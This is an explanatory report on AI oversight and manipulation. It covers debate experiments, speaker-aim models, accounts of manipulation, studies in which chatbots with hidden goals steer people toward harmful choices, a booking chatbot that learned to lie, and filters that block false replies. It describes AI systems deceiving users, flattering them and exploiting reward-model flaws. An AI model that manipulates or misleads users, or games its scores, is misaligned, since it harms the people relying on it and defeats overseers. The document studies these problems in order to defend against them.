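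People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be chance. Debate clearly produced the larger improvement, but the people who read debates started lower and finished only about 9 points above those with an adviser. When the questions covered a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which was not statistically significant.

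Language-model judges had mixed results. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop may be due to chance. Larger panels did not reliably help these judges. When similar models deliberated together, minorities with the correct answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it.

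### Letting the models change their minds

Debaters have to defend their answers even after hearing a good objection. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement. They chose hard academic questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. For up to five turns, each model listed the points of conflict, said which side had the better case on each, and then kept its answer or adopted the other one. A much weaker model made the final decision.

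| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

A coin toss between the two models' answers would have scored 50 percent, so these judges gained almost nothing from the debates beyond a shorter list of answers. The team also tried more capable judges with one of the two pairs of models, and debate then did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

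The judge contributed little to the better result for resolution. The models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. Accuracy therefore depended on whether the models agreed on the right answer. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have given 64.6 percent accuracy, but a judge wouldn't know in advance which model that was. When the team rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time, resolution still averaged about 59 percent, compared with 42 percent for debate. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the answer. Two models could agree on a false answer if they shared an error or tried to deceive the judge.

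The team also tested whether choosing persuasive messages would disrupt this cooperation. One model wrote up to four candidate messages per turn, and the other, told not to check the facts, picked the one that most made it want to switch. Accuracy was 67.5 percent without this selection and between 66.7 and 71.4 percent with it. The largest gain was five more correct answers out of 126, so selecting for persuasion did not clearly help or hurt. The test was also mild, because the choice was among at most four messages from models that were trying to be right.

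### An ordinary chatbot as a single adviser

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the single-adviser setup. If the system sends the most persuasive of 20 candidate replies, the other 19 don't serve as opposing arguments, because the user never reads them and they weren't written to expose errors in the one sent. In the UK political experiments, people heard one side from a chatbot and showed little suspicion of false claims.

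The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect. Khan and colleagues made their adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas a good assistant is usually right and usually tries to be. Elasky and colleagues used a fairer baseline, in which the adviser argued for its own answer, but judges still accepted too many wrong answers until they heard a critic.

In another respect, the comparison makes chatbots look better than they are. A debate judge's choice is at least an attempt to find the correct answer, but a user who gives a thumbs-up or keeps chatting may be reacting to warmth, agreement or a cliffhanger. Adding a critic to argue against the chatbot would not fix this, because the critic could win the thumbs-up by flattering the user more.

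Users can also question a chatbot, which partly substitutes for having an opponent. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, language-model judges became more accurate over additional rounds with a single adviser, as wrong advisers became less persuasive. But when human judges with an adviser chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that they hadn't drawn out the quotations that would have shown it was wrong. An opponent who had read the story could have supplied those quotations without being asked.

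## When choosing by effect becomes manipulation

A debater picks the argument most likely to convince the judge, and a companion chatbot may pick the reply most likely to keep its user talking. Both choices depend on predicting the listener's reaction, so prediction alone cannot make a choice manipulative. Cognitive scientists' formal models of how people choose their words make it easier to see what else matters.

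### What a speaker can aim for

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe a speaker who knows the actual state of the world, *w*, and gives each possible remark *u* a utility *U*. The probability of making the remark is proportional to

$$e^{\alpha U(u)}$$

where a larger α means that the speaker picks the best remark more consistently. This has the same form as the earlier formula for reinforcement learning (RL), with the utility as the score and α as 1/λ. Speakers with different aims have different utilities.

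| Aim | Utility of remark *u* | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | $\log P_L(w \mid u)$ | How strongly the listener believes the truth |
| Pleasure | $\sum_s P_L(s \mid u)\, V(s)$ | How good the listener thinks things are |
| Belief in a chosen conclusion *c* | $\log P_L(c \mid u)$ | How strongly the listener believes *c*, true or not |
| A chosen action *a\** | $\log \pi_L(a^* \mid u)$ | How likely the listener is to do it |
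| The listener's success | $\sum_a \pi_L(a \mid u)\, R(a, w)$ | How well the listener's choice turns out on average |

Here *P_L(s | u)* is the probability the listener gives to state *s* after hearing remark *u*, and *V(s)* is how much the listener would like *s* to be true. The listener takes action *a* with probability *π_L(a | u)*, and *R(a, w)* is the actual value of that action. Scontras and colleagues cover the aims of accurate belief and pleasure. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) added belief in a chosen conclusion, and *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) added the two aims that concern action.

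Most speakers mix their aims. Suppose a friend asks how her cake tasted, and it deserves one star out of five. The speaker gives weight *x* to accurate belief and 1 − *x* to pleasure. The friend's reactions in this table are invented, and *V* is the number of stars.

| Remark | Probability she gives to one star | Stars she expects | Score, x = 0.8 | Score, x = 0.5 | Score, x = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
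| "It was terrible" | 0.90 | 1.1 | **0.14** | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 0.50 | 1.8 | −0.19 | **0.55** | 1.30 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.02 | 4.6 | −2.21 | 0.34 | **2.90** |

A speaker who cares mostly about accuracy gives the harsh verdict, and one who cares mostly about pleasing the listener tells a white lie. If the two goals have equal weight, the best remark is true but vague enough to leave the listener some hope. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) found that people do talk this way, and that a model predicted their choices best when it included a third goal, looking good to the listener.

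Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave language models the same task. The models saw a speaker's true rating of a cake, poem or presentation and chose one of eight remarks. The team used these choices to estimate how much weight the models gave each goal. Instructions to be informative or to be kind shifted the weights as expected, but further than they shift people's. When the team trained two open models on preference data, most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Which model they started with seemed to matter more than which data they used. The models are older, but developers can use the method to measure how far a chatbot trades information for kindness.

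Every utility in the first table, including the one for accurate belief, describes the listener after hearing the remark. Even a speaker who wants only to inform has to predict how the listener will understand each phrase. The moral question is therefore which effect the speaker seeks and how the speaker tries to produce it.

The formulas for the utility of accurate belief and of the listener's success include the actual state *w*, but those for pleasure and for a chosen conclusion do not. A speaker who aimed only to please the listener or lead them to a chosen conclusion would say the same thing whatever the facts were. The reward for the simulated prosecutors also did not depend on the facts.

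Wanting the listener to succeed does not guarantee honesty either. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a listener chose one of three objects whose colors and shapes were worth points. Before the choice, a speaker could send one message about what a color or shape was worth. Speakers who aimed at accurate belief always told the truth, and their listeners earned 0.54 points on average. When speakers aimed at the listener's success instead, they told the truth only 36 percent of the time, and the average rose to 1.28 points. Exaggeration helped because, for example, saying that circles were worth 2 points when they were worth 1 could push the listener toward the best of the three objects.

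The exaggerations did not help when the listener applied the same beliefs to other sets of objects. The average reward there fell to 0.52, slightly below the honest speaker's result. The team then had the speaker consider all nine objects instead of only the three at hand. The share of true messages rose to 53 percent, and the average reward in other sets rose to 0.95. A version that always sent its best message became completely truthful. A speaker that considers a listener's later decisions therefore has more reason to be honest than one that considers only the next decision. The simulated listener believed everything it heard, so these speakers could not lose its trust by lying.

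### Accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He could exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgment, or threaten to withdraw his friendship. People commonly call all of these manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and from coercion, but they disagree about what such tactics have in common.

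On one account, manipulation bypasses the person's reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as well as people imagine. But Irving's tactics don't fit this account, because Tonya is still thinking when she feels guilty or weighs an exaggerated advantage. Some deception even depends on good reasoning, as when a juror draws a sensible conclusion from an invented handwritten note.

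The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely, as hidden influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits lies, misdirection and a chatbot with secret instructions, but it fits guilt trips and nagging badly because they are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden.

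Another possible test for manipulation is whether the influence exploits a weakness. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition by Susser and co-authors in which the manipulator also targets vulnerabilities in how someone makes decisions. A vulnerability can be a common bias, or something personal such as loneliness or a gambling habit. This test covers the guilt trip, but also influences that many people welcome. Organ donor forms that register people unless they object exploit inertia, and they greatly increase registrations.

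*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a fourth view, trickery, as the most influential. On this view, a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is inappropriate. A lie and an undeserved guilt trip both qualify. The paper accepts that this view avoids counterexamples that defeat the hidden-influence and bypassing accounts, but argues that it fails in other ways.

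### Four tests for a system that chooses replies

No single account settles every case, but together they suggest questions that a developer can ask.

**Does the system score the reaction without regard to reasons?** If so, it fails the reasons test, because nothing in the selection favors a good argument over a trick that works equally well. A score for continued chatting or approval clearly fails. So does a score for opinion change, although the replies it selects may still be full of reasons, as they were in the UK political experiments. A system that fails doesn't protect the listener from such tricks, but that doesn't show that any particular reply is manipulative.

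Researchers can test directly whether a chatbot's influence would survive disclosure. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward a harmful conclusion. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a warning, followed by labels that named its tactics and the hidden aims they might serve. Belief in the claim the chatbot promoted rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without disclosure and by 3.3 points with it.

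The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the labels came from that plan. Ordinary chatbots have no such record, and inferring the tactics from the text was unreliable. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same 100 replies, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot with similar warnings, so part of the drop may come from a general distrust that would have made good advice less effective too.

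Disclosure can weaken honest evidence. In an experiment by Barnett and colleagues, 723 people judged whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more than five inches. They knew that one contestant earned a reward if they decided "longer" and the other if they decided "shorter", and that each contestant could show them one stick. Two thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the "longer" contestant, they leaned towards the opposite side, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the other participants stayed at 50.1.

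Leaning the other way was reasonable, because a contestant with a better stick would have shown it. So a listener who learns of a speaker's motive may give true evidence less weight even if no one has manipulated them. The disclosure test works best when it checks whether the influence depends on the listener's ignorance, rather than whether disclosure reduces it at all.

One test for manipulation is whether the listener ends up with truer beliefs. This catches lies and misleading omissions, but it requires choosing what to compare the reply with, since a reply can leave someone better informed than silence would but worse informed than an honest answer would. The test also misses pressure that creates no false belief, as when someone gives in to a guilt trip, which can happen even if they know all the facts.

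**Would the listener endorse the change later?** Listeners can approve of a change because it altered their tastes, as with the recommender and its celebrity feuds. Their answer is more informative if they are asked again after learning the AI's aim. When Smith and colleagues finally told all participants about the chatbot's aim, people who had seen no labels lowered their ratings of its advice. On three of five measures, their ratings fell more than those of people who had seen the labels.

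### Hard examples

In the bakery example, the tactful correction, reply (b), was more likely than the blunt one to leave the user with the right belief. The chatbot could tell the user that it had chosen gentle words to make the correction easier to accept, and reply (b) would still have this advantage.

Some people defend tactful framing by arguing that every wording influences the listener. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a passenger on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't entitle him to push a rival for the same job out of the door. Reply (b) is justified because its tact helps the friend accept the correction. "It wasn't amazing" is harder to defend, because it spares her feelings by leaving her unsure. She may prefer that at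 a birthday party, but not if she is about to open a bakery.

Whether a true but one-sided case is manipulative depends heavily on what the listener expects. Suppose the hidden sticks measure 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and so average 6. The contestant arguing for "shorter" can show the two-inch stick, which is real but points to the wrong answer. A judge who knows the contestant's aim can allow for this, and an opponent can show a longer stick. A user who takes a chatbot for a neutral adviser has neither protection, so statements that would be fair advocacy in a courtroom may be manipulation when they come from a chatbot.

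Encouragement to stop smoking often works through feeling more than evidence. If a smoker has asked for help, a message such as "You've managed nine days, and this craving will pass" needs no concealment, and the smoker will probably be grateful for it later. The truth test is little help here, because the message barely changes what the smoker believes about the world. If the chatbot instead falsely claims that a single cigarette would undo all the benefit of those nine days, it is behaving like the exaggerating speaker in the simulations, who lies to produce a good choice. The smoker may still endorse the outcome, but the claim works only while the smoker doesn't know it's false, and discovering the lie could make the next piece of advice useless. For someone who has said they don't want to quit, even honest encouragement can turn into nagging if it is repeated.

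Reply (d) is true praise that leaves out the error. If a system sends it because praise pleases people, disclosing that reason would ruin the effect, since the user would ask about the error. The user would also be unlikely to endorse the omission after the meeting at the bank. The result of the truth test depends on what (d) is compared with. It is no worse than silence, because the user already believed the wrong figure, but compared with (b) it cuts the chance of a correct belief from 80 to 10 percent.

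A system that selects replies by truth alone also sends (d). It passes the reasons test because it isn't aiming for any reaction, but it misleads the user just as badly. A developer therefore has to check outcomes as well as the score.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Most accounts of manipulation describe a person who wants something, but a reward model has no opinion about what a user ought to believe or feel. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that the trickery account is therefore hard to apply when the AI itself, rather than a person using it, seems to be the manipulator. The usual view is that AI systems lack intentions, although recent advances have revived the debate.

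One response is that only people manipulate, sometimes using AI as a tool. This keeps responsibility with people, but it doesn't cover deception that nobody intended. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot, for example, learned to lie without being told to. If manipulation requires an intention, nobody manipulated its users, yet a real customer it lied to would be as badly off as the victim of a deliberate fraud.

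The opposite response is to define the wrong by behavior. *AI Deception* (2023) counts a system as deceptive if it regularly behaves in ways that tend to create false beliefs in users, and does so because it is optimizing for something other than truth. The booking chatbot fits this definition whether or not it has beliefs or goals. The word may lose some of its moral meaning when defined this way, because people normally blame a manipulator for choosing to manipulate.

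Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish incentives from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. It may never act on that incentive, for example because it has too little training or ability. It may also manipulate people without such an incentive, by imitating manipulative text. They describe a system as having intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects an objective.

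They cite a more exact definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which a system roughly intends an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better. Best-of-N selection meets these conditions almost by construction. By this standard, Chai's system intended its replies to get users to write back, but it did not intend to mislead them, because its score did not account for how a reply got users to write back.

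That combination resembles another view that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, in which a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. Choosing replies by their effect, without checking how they achieve it, is reckless in this sense. The definitions are harder to apply after reinforcement learning, which leaves no discarded candidates to inspect. The same researchers insist that designers remain responsible for safety in any case. Whether or not the model itself counts as manipulative, a company that finds in its own tests that a score rewards false reassurance can foresee that using the score will produce it.

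### Experiments with a hidden aim

Two randomized experiments measured how a chatbot affects people when it tries to steer them without telling them. Both gave the chatbot its aim in written instructions instead of training it on people's reactions, so they don't show how often choosing replies by their effect leads to such steering.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, assigned 233 people to either financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as handling a conflict with a friend. Each domain had three scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three GPT-4o agents for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral agent had instructions to help. The second had a hidden aim of steering the person to a particular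 harmful option, for which it could earn 100 points. It could earn 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

| Outcome | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% or 35.8% | 61.4% or 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
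| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract and results section give different values for two of the financial figures, so the table shows both. Whichever values are used, the hidden aim raised harmful choices by at least 25 percentage points. The list of tactics had no detectable further effect on these rates, so someone could make a chatbot manipulative by giving it a hidden aim, without knowing any psychology.

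Few participants seemed to notice the agent's hidden aim. In the financial scenarios, 86.8 percent of those who talked to that agent found it helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral agent. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 86.4 and 87.1 percent, so user approval would have been nearly useless as a warning. But the choices were hypothetical, the products had no brands, and the six groups averaged only 39 people. Someone spending their own money might look more carefully at a product with no reviews.

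*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much larger evaluation, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers treat manipulation as harmful in itself because it circumvents or weakens people's capacity to reason, and they measured manipulation separately from its results.

Participants considered a public policy, divided an investment between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. About a third read cards that favored one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. One version was instructed to use manipulative cues, and the other was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants could commit part of their bonus payment, for example by donating to a campaign or investing in their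 chosen funds. At the end, they learned that the campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious.

A language model checked the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent of those from the other version. But the two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on policy opinions, and both changed opinions more than the cards did.

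Results varied by subject. In finance, both the version told to manipulate and the version told not to deceive beat the cards at reversing people's preferences and getting them to invest their bonus. The version told to manipulate did better than the other only at strengthening existing preferences. In health, the version told to manipulate reversed more preferences than the other version or the cards, while the version told not to deceive was less likely than the cards to strengthen existing ones. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK and US on most measures.

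The number of manipulative cues and the amount of belief change are therefore poor guides to each other. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning opponents and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the team did not correct for the number of correlations it tested. If they reflect real effects, a reranker trained on belief change might avoid appeals to guilt but still favor maligning opponents. The measure of belief change also includes people who responded to good arguments, so it can't show how much of the influence was manipulative.

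### Legal and company rules

Under European law, whether manipulation is prohibited depends mainly on its outcome. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they "cause or are likely to cause... significant harm". The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), published before the Act became law, proposed a definition of deception that required both an intentional act and likely significant harm. The booking chatbot would have been difficult to classify under that definition.

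The harm threshold excludes trivial cases, such as a shop assistant's flattery, but it also makes some clear wrongs hard to cover. A customer who misses a play because a chatbot lied about the tickets has probably not suffered significant harm, while someone a chatbot encourages to return to gambling may well have. Akbulut and colleagues measure smaller effects partly because harms that are minor for each person may be large across a society. They also point out that developers can observe a model's behavior before release, but can see harm to users only afterwards.

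AI companies have begun to address manipulation in their documents. Akbulut and colleagues list examples from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Google DeepMind first published results from its evaluation in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework. But training a model to raise a score can override a written rule, as it did with the simulated prosecutors.

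### The tests applied to the earlier cases

The booking chatbot fails all four tests. Its score didn't include reasons, the lie worked only because users couldn't see the error message, users came away with a false belief, and no one would endorse being misled once they arrived at the theater.

Chai's selection fails the reasons test, but whether it is manipulative also depends on the conversation. People who want an exciting story may not mind learning that the app picks the replies most likely to keep them writing. A cliffhanger sent in reply to a goodbye is different, because the user has just said they want to leave.

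Training on approval does worst on the truth test, because Claude's users gave favorable ratings to conversations that seemed to leave them with false beliefs. Some users acted on Claude's advice and regretted it within the same conversation, so that influence failed the endorsement test.

The UK reranker is a more borderline case. It fails the reasons test and made replies slightly less accurate, but people mostly received claims they could examine and reject. The experiments didn't test whether participants still welcomed the change once they knew how the system had chosen its replies.

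X partly discloses how it ranks posts by publishing its ranking code, although few users will ever read it. The 2023 audit of Twitter is evidence that the algorithm's choice of political posts fails the endorsement test.

Debaters fail the reasons test as clearly as the reranker does. But the judge knows that both sides are trying to win, so their influence doesn't depend on hiding that aim. In the experiments where debate worked, it also passed the truth test.

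## Constraints applied when the reply is chosen

A developer who finds that a score rewards false reassurance can change the rule that picks among the candidate replies, without retraining the model. The simplest changes add an estimate of each reply's truth to that rule.

### Four rules for the bakery replies

The candidate replies in the bakery example were (a) praise for the wrong revenue figure, (b) a tactful correction, (c) a blunt correction and (d) true praise of the layout that leaves out the error. This table shows the results of applying four rules to the example's invented scores, with the reply selected under each rule in bold.

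| Rule | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted approval | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Approval plus truth, equal weights | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.27 | **1.74** |
| Discard if truth is below 0.9, then highest approval | discarded | 0.60 | 0.30 | **0.75** |
| Highest probability of a right belief | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The sum and the filter both block the false praise, but they select (d), so the user still goes to the bank with the wrong figure. Changing the weights or the threshold can't fix this, because (d) scores higher than (b) on both approval and truth. Reply (d) therefore has the higher sum under any weights, and any threshold low enough to admit (b) also admits (d). Giving approval more than 84 percent of the total weight makes the result worse, because the sum then selects (a).

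Adding the two scores also works only if they are on comparable scales. Multiplying every approval score by six would not affect plain best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but it would give (a) the highest sum. Reward models trained on comparisons produce scores with no natural scale or upper limit, so a pleasing enough falsehood can outscore any true reply. For a similar reason, Han and colleagues at Meta suggested a minimum helpfulness score instead of a weighted sum.

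A truth filter avoids this problem because a discarded reply can't be chosen, however much the listener would approve of it. The filter requires a probability of truth for each candidate, a threshold, and a fallback to send when no candidate passes. The developer also has to decide what counts as a true reply. If every claim has to be true, the filter penalizes replies that make many claims, while a vague compliment passes easily. For example, six independent claims that are each 98 percent likely to be true have only an 89 percent chance of all being true, so a reply containing them fails at a threshold of 0.9.

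If the filter uses the share of true claims instead, padding can get a false claim past it. A reply with three true claims and one false one scores 75 percent, and adding six true but irrelevant claims raises that to 90 percent. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this weakness in a training reward called FactGRPO, which gives an off-topic true claim the same credit as a relevant one. Another reward it examined, FAITH, gives credit for brevity.

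Ranking by right belief requires the most information, because the system has to know the correct answer and predict what the user will believe after reading each reply. This rule can also favor a reply that contains a falsehood. A reply that gave the correct revenue but falsely added that banks prosecute people for such mistakes might fix the figure in the user's mind better than (b) does. The two rules work better together, because a truth filter could remove that reply and (b) would then rank highest on right belief. But if the system's own answer is wrong, ranking by "right" belief picks the reply most likely to convince the user of the error.

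### How a checker's errors add up

A truth filter is only as accurate as its checker, the program or model that estimates whether a reply is true. Suppose, as before, that one draw in ten praises the bakery's wrong total and that this praise always gets the highest predicted approval. Suppose also that the checker passes every true reply and one false reply in ten. Each draw then has a 1 percent chance of being false praise that passes the checker. The system sends false praise if at least one of its N candidates is false and passes, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N.

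| Candidates (N) | No filter | Checker misses 10% of false replies | Checker misses 1% of false replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

The filter helps at every N, but it helps less as the number of candidates grows. To keep false praise at 1 percent with 20 candidates, the checker would have to catch 99.5 percent of it. False praise increases with more candidates because the system ranks replies by approval after filtering. If it instead picked at random among the replies that passed, about 1.1 percent of its picks would be false, however many candidates it drew.

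These figures assume that the checker errs independently on each candidate. If it instead missed every false reply on one question in ten and made no errors on the rest, 20 candidates would produce false praise 8.8 percent of the time instead of 18, but the filter would give no protection on that tenth of questions. The features that make a falsehood convincing to people may also make a checker more likely to miss it, in which case the false replies most likely to win approval would pass the filter more often than average.

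Checker errors also matter more when the model is often wrong. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the share of passing replies that are wrong as

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

where α is the share of the model's replies that are correct and ε is the share of wrong replies that the checker passes. With ε at 10 percent, the result is 1.1 percent for a model that is right nine times in ten and 47 percent for one that is right one time in ten.

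The team tested this on mathematics problems, grouped by how many attempts the model needed before a solution passed an automated check. Human experts judged 28 percent of the passing solutions wrong when two attempts were enough, 35 percent when it took three or four, and 49 percent when it took five to eight. Two language models that judged the same solutions also found more errors in the harder groups, but they missed many, calling only 24.4 and 12.6 percent of the solutions in the hardest group wrong.

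Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep generating computer programs until one passes a standard set of tests, which misses some bugs. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass these tests and then fail a more thorough set. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) has since replicated this pattern. Extra attempts produce more programs that pass, without making the tests any better at catching bugs.

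The researchers then scored each correct program as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. Even when they ignored the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model and a high penalty it was zero, so returning nothing would have been better. A chatbot with a truth filter likewise needs an acceptable fallback, such as a clarifying question or "I don't know".

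### How well checkers catch subtle errors

Errors are still common enough for this to matter. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 test in which models summarized a document they had been given. The latest models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic added claims that the document didn't support, at rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate, 5.6 percent.

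*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can pick the one accurate reply out of four. Some of the inaccurate replies came from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. The best judge, Contextual AI's LMUnit, scored 87.2 percent, compared with 82.7 for Claude Opus 4 and 75.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the test, because *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that about half of 20 suspicious items from RewardBench 2's factuality section were mislabelled.

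Filtering replies is harder than ranking them, because a filter has to judge each reply on its own. In *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a test on long replies, GPT-4o identified the best reply 60.9 percent of the time when it saw the alternatives together, but only 41.1 percent when it scored each one separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6 to 40.8 percent. The models often gave several replies the same score, which counted as a failure. The test covered overall quality, not truth alone, but a filter compares the same kind of separate score with its threshold.

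The team also hid false statements in replies of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, one per thousand tokens, and put similar but true statements in the same places in a second version. GPT-4o was worse at telling the two versions apart when the replies were longer and when the error was in the middle. A smaller reward model that outputs only a number was less affected by length, but it detected errors best near the end. A persuasive system that sends long messages full of claims is therefore harder to check.

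Dedicated fact-checking systems look up evidence for each claim. In *LLMpedia* (2026), human reviewers agreed with a model 88 to 94 percent of the time when it judged an encyclopedia claim supported or the evidence insufficient, but less often when it judged a claim refuted. In *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI news reporting, the AI judge was also more reliable at confirming claims than at calling them false.

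Some of that disagreement came from the human experts, who often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI had flagged as false and the experts had accepted. In 60 percent of cases, the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

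Wrongly discarding a true reply can do harm even when the system has other candidates. Specific claims give a checker more to reject than vague ones do, so a strict checker may leave mainly vague replies like (d).

How hard an error is to detect also depends on what the checker needs to know. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) suggests that language models can find most errors that conflict with the surrounding text or with common sense, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams. Errors are harder to find when detecting them requires knowledge of the world. The bakery's revenue is easy to check because the plan contains all three numbers and a program can multiply them. Checking a claim about how many bakeries fail in their first year would require a source.

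### Limiting how hard the system selects

A developer can also limit how strongly the system favors high scores, because the highest score among many candidates is often partly due to error. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

For example, suppose that a reply's quality equals its rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, except that the top 5 percent have a quality of 0 because they score highly only through a flaw in the reward model. A single draw has an average quality of 0.45. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.62 because it usually finds a good reply and misses the flawed ones. Best-of-12 gives 0.47 and best-of-20 gives 0.32, which is worse than a single draw, even though the average score rises with the number of draws.

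In general, if *q(u)* is the average true quality of replies whose scores rank at *u*, best-of-N produces an average quality of

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Khalaf and colleagues give conditions under which this average has at most one turning point as N grows. Quality can then rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. To find the peak with their tuning method, HedgeTune, the developer collects replies that have both a reward model score and a trusted measure of quality, converts the scores to ranks, and solves for the N at which one more candidate would stop helping, which is 4 in the example.

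The method can also tune softened best-of-N, which picks candidate *i* at random with probability

$$\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where *s_i* is the candidate's score. With τ near zero, this is ordinary best-of-N, and with a very large τ, it is a random choice among the candidates. The best τ is the one at which, among the replies the system sends, a higher score rank no longer goes with higher quality.

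In one experiment, the team took 60,000 replies to a single prompt and made the reward model's scores misleading only for the highest-scoring ones. Even when this affected just the top 5 percent, tuned softening raised true quality by 10 percent over ordinary best-of-N, starting at about 50 candidates. In a more realistic test, small reward models learned from the choices of a larger one, which served as the measure of true quality. In some of the training data, a quarter of the labels were wrong. When adding candidates eventually made the replies worse, tuning found a setting close to the peak.

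The method's main cost is obtaining the trusted measure. A company can pay for a few thousand careful judgments once and then use the cheap reward model for every message, but the setting is only as good as those judgments.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual replies, because a reward model learns from ordinary replies and scores strange ones less reliably. They trained a small network on ordinary replies to reproduce the reward model's internal features. The network's error is larger for unfamiliar kinds of replies, so the error measures how unusual a reply is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the reply with the highest result.

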